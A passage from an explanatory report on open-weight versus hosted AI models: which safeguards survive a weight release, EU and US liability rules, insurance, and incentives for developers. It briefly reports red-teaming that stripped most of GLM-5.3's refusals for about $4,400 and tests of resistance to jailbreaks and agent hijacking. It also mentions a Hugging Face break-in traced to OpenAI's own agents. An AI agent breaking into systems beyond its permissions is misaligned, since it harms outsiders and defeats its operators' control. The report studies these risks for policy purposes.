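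Competition probably explains much of this. OpenAI had few rivals in 2019, though other researchers had built a similar model before its nine-month delay ended. If a developer held back an open model for nine months today, a rival would probably publish a better one in that time. Irreversibility gives developers the same reason to wait as it did in 2019, but they now lose more ground to rivals by waiting.

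### Which safety work survives

A developer that takes irreversibility seriously should put its effort into protections that still work on other people's machines. Few do.

| Safety work | What happens to it in a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | It stays, though a user can train the model on such material or supply it in a request |
| Training the model to refuse | It stays until a user removes it |
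| Screening requests, monitoring use, checking identities and banning accounts | It is missing unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Repairing vulnerable software before the release | It protects that software from known flaws, whichever model an attacker uses |

The best evidence for filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025). They removed text about dangerous biology from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after training, and filtering did no noticeable harm to their other abilities. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information included in a request, so filtering is weaker protection against a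 user who can find the information elsewhere. The models were much smaller than GLM-5.3, so the result may not hold for the largest ones.

A developer has to filter the data before training, when it may not know how capable the model will be or whether it will publish the weights. The prospect of an irreversible release may therefore make it more careful only after it is too late to filter. OpenAI filtered dangerous biological and chemical material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but it reused filters it had developed for GPT-4o, a hosted model, so it would probably have had them even if it had never planned to release weights.

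Filtering the original training data wouldn't have solved Z.AI's problem either. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and the model card attributes every improvement to later training. To limit the model's hacking ability, Z.AI would have had to change that later training, which also made the model better at writing software. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as repairing one. A developer that sells its model to programmers would lose customers by removing those skills, whereas few customers would miss detailed knowledge of dangerous germs.

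Refusals can still be worth including, even though a skilled user can remove them. In Commey's model, they have no effect on sophisticated attackers, but they deter some opportunists, who give up after a refusal, and obstruct some defenders. Including them is worthwhile if the misuse they prevent would do more harm than the loss of the defensive work they obstruct, assuming they don't affect the release's other benefits and drawbacks. Anthropic's tests don't show whether this condition holds, because they measured how often people who tried to get past the safeguards could succeed, not how many people would try.

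A growing part of the danger comes from the software around the weights. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge, points to the "harness", the software that lets a model act as an agent by opening files or running code. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face adds that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including an agent's permissions and whether it works in an isolated environment. A host that supplies the harness can set those limits. Someone who downloads the weights can build a harness without them, and testing the model alone before release may not reveal what it could do in that harness.

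### Comparing developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter controls on AI, asks independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind received a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.AI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, received grades in the D range. The three companies with the highest grades mainly sold hosted access, while all of the others except xAI were known for publishing weights.

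That seems to be evidence against the idea that irreversible release makes developers careful, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Three of the four open-weight developers are Chinese. According to Commey, China requires public AI services to follow rules on content, data and privacy, and requires some to complete security assessments. A company may work hard to meet those requirements and get little credit for it in an index that emphasises catastrophic risks.

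The leaders also had more capable models, which gave them more reason to test for extreme dangers. A company that is short of staff and chips may skip tests that a richer one can run, whether it hosts its models or releases their weights.

Neither hosting its models nor having money is enough to make a company careful. xAI, an American company that mainly hosts its models, did about as badly as the Chinese developers. Meta is far richer than Anthropic but also received a D-range grade. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

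The index also covers much more than testing before release, including company governance and whistleblower protection, and it relies heavily on what companies disclose. A host can describe how it monitors users and bans accounts, while a company that only publishes weights has no such programme to describe. A fairer test of the irreversibility argument would count only work done before release, such as retraining a model to see how dangerous it could become. On that measure, OpenAI's work on gpt-oss might compare well with what many hosts publish about their own models.

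Safeguards also differ among developers that share a country and a method of delivery. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed. But according to NIST's summary, GLM-5.2 appeared potentially more robust than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested, both to attempts to talk it out of its refusals and to attempts to hijack it when it worked as an agent. None of these developers could recall their weights, so irreversibility can't explain the apparent difference.

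## Who pays when outsiders are harmed?

Developers that host their models and those that publish weights have each been careful about only some dangers. Making them pay for harm could give both a more consistent reason to be careful. But a liability rule can cost one group more than the other, and the EU is about to apply one to all commercial software.

### Europe's new rules on defective software

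The *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024) applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. A correction made that date one day earlier, as Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains.

Under the Directive, an injured person can claim compensation from the maker of a defective product without showing that the maker was careless. They still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect.

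Lawyers used to disagree about whether software counted as a product. The Directive treats it as one whether people install it, use it through the cloud or subscribe to it, so a host can't avoid the Directive by calling its model a service. It is less clear whether weights count, because the Directive excludes information, including source code. A developer might argue that a file of numbers is closer to source code than to software, since it does nothing until someone loads it into a program.

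A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software, or from a missing safety update, within its control. Control includes the ability to supply updates.

A host plainly has control over its product. Suppose people discover in March that a common question makes a hosted medical assistant recommend dangerous doses, and in June a patient follows that advice and falls ill. The host can't defend itself by showing that the assistant seemed safe at launch. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but for a product still under the maker's control, that knowledge includes what people learned in March.

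An open-weight developer can publish a repaired version, so a court might decide that it has control too. But the developer isn't liable if the owner of a copy fails to install a safety update that the developer supplied. That gives the developer a reason to publish repairs even when it earns nothing from them. An outsider hurt by an unrepaired copy, though, would have to seek compensation from the copy's owner.

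Hosts are also likely to have more evidence that victims can use. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and presumes the product defective if the company refuses. A host may have the whole conversation that led to an injury, while an open-weight developer has its training and test records but not the logs from copies that others run privately.

Contracts can't limit an injured person's claim under the Directive, so the $100 cap in Anthropic's terms wouldn't apply to such a claim. The right to claim normally expires ten years after the product goes on the market.

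The new law's starting date also affects released weights and hosted models differently. Moonshot and Z.AI published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 before December, so the old law probably governs those versions however long people use them. A hosted model launched before December comes under the new law once the host substantially modifies it, because the modified version counts as a new product under the Directive.

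### Harms and victims outside the Directive

Any natural person can claim under the Directive, including a bystander who never used the product, but companies can't. The Directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property that isn't purely for professional use, and loss of data not used professionally. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves give anyone a claim, though other laws may.

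These limits leave out much of the harm that AI can do to outsiders.

| What happens | Can the victim claim under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient falls ill | Possibly, if a court blames defective software and not just wrong information |
| A defective AI agent deletes someone's family photographs | Yes, if recovering them costs money or is impossible |
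| Fraudsters use a model to write fake invoices | No, because lost money alone doesn't count |
| AI agents break into a company's servers | No, because the victim is a company |
| Someone makes a fake sexual image of a stranger | Only if the model is defective and the image causes a medically recognised psychological injury |

A 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper leaves it uncertain whether wrong advice from a chatbot makes it a defective product under EU law. The newspaper's health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old product liability law that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper defective. A chatbot's answer is also information, but software produces it, and a court could find the software defective.

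ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the financial losses their AI agent causes. The Directive won't change that, although a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries.

A victim of deliberate misuse faces a further difficulty, because they have to show that the model was defective. If it was, the maker can't reduce its liability by blaming a criminal who exploited the defect. But a model that helps a poisoner may be working as designed. A court could decide that the public is entitled to expect such a model to refuse. It would then have to decide whether the public is also entitled to expect refusals that users can't remove, which open-weight developers don't yet know how to provide.

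In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, says the AI Act is enough.

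One Green member wants those rules to cover testing and development. That would fill a gap, because a developer can defend itself under the Directive by proving that it never placed a product on the market or put it into service. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that contributed most to the Hugging Face break-in. According to Stanciuc, Sam Altman has since suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

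### Free software and late governments

The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model for research is probably exempt. If a company then builds that model into a medical device, the company, not the university, is liable for any defect in the model.

Software isn't exempt just because it is free, since a company can supply a free product in the course of a commercial activity. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, doubts that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, though he isn't sure.

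Moonshot and Z.AI also sell hosted access to their open models, so a court may well treat their releases as commercial. The Directive also describes open-source licences as ones that let anyone run, change and distribute the software, which is an obstacle for Kimi K3 because its licence requires large hosting companies to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The exemption therefore seems likely to protect universities and hobbyists more than the companies that publish the most capable open weights.

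A victim may still struggle to collect compensation from a developer in China. The Directive lets victims claim from a foreign product's importer or from the maker's appointed representative in the EU, but a free download may have neither.

National governments have to write the Directive into their own law, and many are late. Reed Smith found in August 2026 that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no known progress. Germany published its law on October 27, according to Januschewsky, but Austria's government hadn't sent a bill to parliament by December 4. A directive binds governments, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on it directly against a company.

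The rules will also differ somewhat between countries. Finland's draft leaves out the defence for undiscoverable defects, while Germany and several others keep it (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A developer that released weights with an undiscoverable defect could be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

### What the AI Act requires of open models

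The EU's AI Act works mainly through duties and fines, which don't compensate victims. It exempts open-source providers of general-purpose models from some of the duties it places on other providers of such models. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) explains that open-source providers don't have to draw up technical documentation or prepare information for companies that build on the model.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists a separate exemption that frees foreign open-source providers from appointing a representative in the EU. This saves them some paperwork, but it may leave an injured person with nobody in Europe to sue.

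These exemptions end if a model presents systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Openness can reasonably replace some documentation, because outsiders can examine the model themselves. But it doesn't make a dangerous model safe, and under Recital 104 it isn't enough to exempt the provider of a systemic-risk model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says such a provider must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security, even if the model is open-source.

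Someone who modifies a model can become responsible for it too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under their main test, as described in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a person may become a provider by modifying a model with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

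That test misses a cheap and dangerous kind of modification. Anthropic's team spent only about $4,400 on computing to remove most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Someone who did the same and published the result would fall far below the threshold.

The Product Liability Directive has a better test for this purpose. Where product-safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes a product's original purpose or performance in a way the maker didn't foresee and creates or increases a danger. Anyone who makes such a change outside the maker's control and then supplies the product commercially counts as its manufacturer. But a hobbyist who posts an altered copy for free is probably exempt. The original developer can argue that the defect didn't exist when it released the weights, so the injured person may be able to claim only from the user who hurt them.

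### American laws and lawsuits

California's law on frontier models, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law more closely. The act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

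Neither law exempts open weights, though an open-weight developer can't report incidents it doesn't know about.

The penalties are small and apply to failures such as not publishing or not reporting, regardless of the harm a model has done. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for one that just meets the $500 million threshold. New York can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts its legislature first approved. Neither law gives injured outsiders a right to sue, so they must rely on ordinary liability law.

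California has changed that law slightly. Since January 2026, under AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Another law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break certain safety rules. A company that ran a companion chatbot on downloaded weights would count as its operator, but the developer of the weights wouldn't.

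The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in San Francisco in August 2025 after his suicide. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn users of its dangers. In their complaint, they say OpenAI's own system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that their son broke its terms of use.

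A similar case against Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, could matter for open-weight developers too. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let claims proceed that the app was a defective product and that Google was liable as the maker of a component. If other courts accept that reasoning about Google, they might hold a developer liable when another company builds the developer's weights into a harmful app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court will rule on either claim in this case.

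Most of these suits concern users, but outsiders have also sued. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, claiming that ChatGPT had strengthened his delusions about her. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had banned the shooter's account months earlier without alerting the police. The family of a girl injured in the shooting sued the company.

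The Tumbler Ridge claim shows how monitoring can increase a host's liability, because a company that has seen a warning sign is easier to blame than one that never looked. This could make hosts respond to warnings more carefully or keep fewer records.

No well-known suit seeks compensation from an open-weight developer because someone used a downloaded copy of its model to injure or defraud people, though a lesser-known one may exist. Developers of open models have faced copyright suits, but those mostly concern training data. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that make fake nude images, but not the developers of the underlying models.

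The absence of such suits doesn't mean that open weights do less harm. Even if a fraud victim manages to identify the model, its developer may blame the fraudster or whoever altered the copy. At present, hosts probably expect to pay for a larger share of harm than developers who release weights, especially harm to their users. The difference is likely to be much smaller for harm to outsiders, because American courts are often reluctant to make one party pay for another's crime.

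### Should responsibility follow control?

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. In *Responsibility follows control*, he holds the model's developer responsible for training, testing and release, the company that builds an agent responsible for the agent's permissions, and the user responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to Drupal, whose developers aren't responsible when someone uses it to run a fraudulent website but must handle reports of security flaws properly.

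This is fair in that it doesn't blame people for things they couldn't have prevented. It also puts the cost on someone who can reduce the danger. A model's developer can't know that a company has let an agent delete its customer records without approval, but the company can change that setting in a minute.

If responsibility depends on control, a developer can avoid it by giving up control. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a developer hosting its model spends $3 million a year on monitoring and expects to pay another $5 million for the abuse it misses. If publishing the weights ended both its control and its responsibility, it would save $8 million a year, while abuse would probably increase because nobody would be monitoring use. If that saving were more than the profit it lost from hosting, the developer would gain financially by making outsiders less safe.

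An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a similar problem. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model, but only the copies they controlled. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

Buytaert has a partial reply, because he counts the release itself as a decision the developer controls. He accepts that the release may be anyone's last chance to meaningfully control a very dangerous model. He would let a government block a release given clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

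That reply works for catastrophes, but his argument leaves liability for fraud and harassment mainly with the users who commit them. Victims often can't find those users, or the users can't pay. To remove the reward for giving up control, a court would have to hold the developer liable for the foreseeable results of its release, including some misuse. Open-weight developers would object that this makes them pay for strangers' crimes. Such liability would also discourage some useful releases.

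Buytaert mentions another rule that fits hosts better. In many US states, a bar that serves a visibly drunk customer can be liable if the customer later hurts someone. A host that ignores a user's obvious preparations for an attack is in a similar position. An open-weight developer is more like a shop that sold someone a bottle last year, since it has no chance to notice that the buyer is drunk.

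### When the rules apply only to downstream companies

Regulators could also leave developers alone and regulate the companies that adapt their models, such as a firm that turns a general model into a medical assistant. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari analysed this approach in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). In their analysis, a developer chooses how safe and capable to make a general model, a specialist then improves it for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. They found that a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the finished product less safe than no standard would.

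In an invented example, each point of safety in the finished product brings the developer and the specialist $10 million each, because customers value safety. A company that adds n points pays n² million dollars, so five points cost $25 million and nine cost $81 million. With no regulation, each company makes the most profit by adding five points. The product then has 10 points of safety, and each company makes a profit of $75 million.

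Now a regulator requires the specialist's product to score at least nine. The developer realises that the specialist must make up any shortfall, so it adds nothing. The specialist adds all nine points and is left with $9 million. The developer makes $90 million, and the product's score has fallen from 10 to nine.

A stronger rule that applies to both companies can fix this. If the developer must add at least six points and the finished product must score 12, each company adds six and makes $84 million. Both are better off than without regulation, because each can now rely on the other to add its six points. Laufer and colleagues reach the same general conclusion in their model.

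Placing rules only on downstream companies is most dangerous when those companies have little choice of model. If several developers offered similar models, a downstream company facing a strict rule would prefer one that needed less work to comply, and developers would compete to supply it. The example also assumes that safety earns money. Protecting outsiders often doesn't, and the developer may then have no safety work to cut back, so even a weak standard could help.

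The EU's exemption for non-commercial software similarly places liability on downstream companies, since a company that builds a free model into its product has to pay for the model's defects. But a company that has to pay for any injury from a defective product gains by preventing more injuries, whereas one that only has to meet the minimum standard in Laufer and colleagues' model can stop once it does.

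### Insurance and damages too large to pay

Insurers could make developers pay for risk in advance by charging careless ones higher premiums. Some are instead trying to avoid covering AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for claims involving generative AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use its own.

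These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, whether the model is hosted or downloaded. An accounting firm that loses its cover might ask a host to promise compensation for the model's mistakes, and a large firm might get it. A developer has little reason to promise the same to a firm that downloaded its model for free.

Developers have trouble getting enough insurance too. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was insured for up to $300 million against AI risks, though some people familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Anthropic had just agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case brought by authors.

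Insurers worry especially about one fault causing thousands of losses at the same time. They normally pay the few customers who have accidents from the premiums of the many who don't, but that fails when everyone uses the same model. A host can stop the losses by switching the model off, and its insurer can inspect its safeguards every year and adjust the premium. An insurer covering a release of open weights would have to estimate the risk from years of use by strangers, and the developer could do little to reduce that risk after the release.

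No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone cause $20 billion of damage, and that $30 million of extra safety work would halve that chance. The work would prevent $100 million of damage on average, far more than it costs. But a company with $2 billion to lose would reduce its own expected loss by only $10 million, so it would save money by skipping the work. The work would pay for itself only if the company had at least $6 billion to lose.

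Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and it applies to both hosts and open-weight developers. It may be worse for open weights if the damage can grow for longer before anyone stops it. It is certainly worse for a small company or hobbyist who alters a large developer's weights, because they can do as much damage as the large developer but have almost no assets to lose.

Governments could require developers to hold insurance or set money aside before a release, though insurers might refuse to cover the largest risks. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a model causes an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would pay while it still had the money, and other developers would expect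 the same treatment.

This would probably work better against hosts. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. If someone running a private copy of an open model came just as close to causing a disaster, the developer and the courts might never hear about it.
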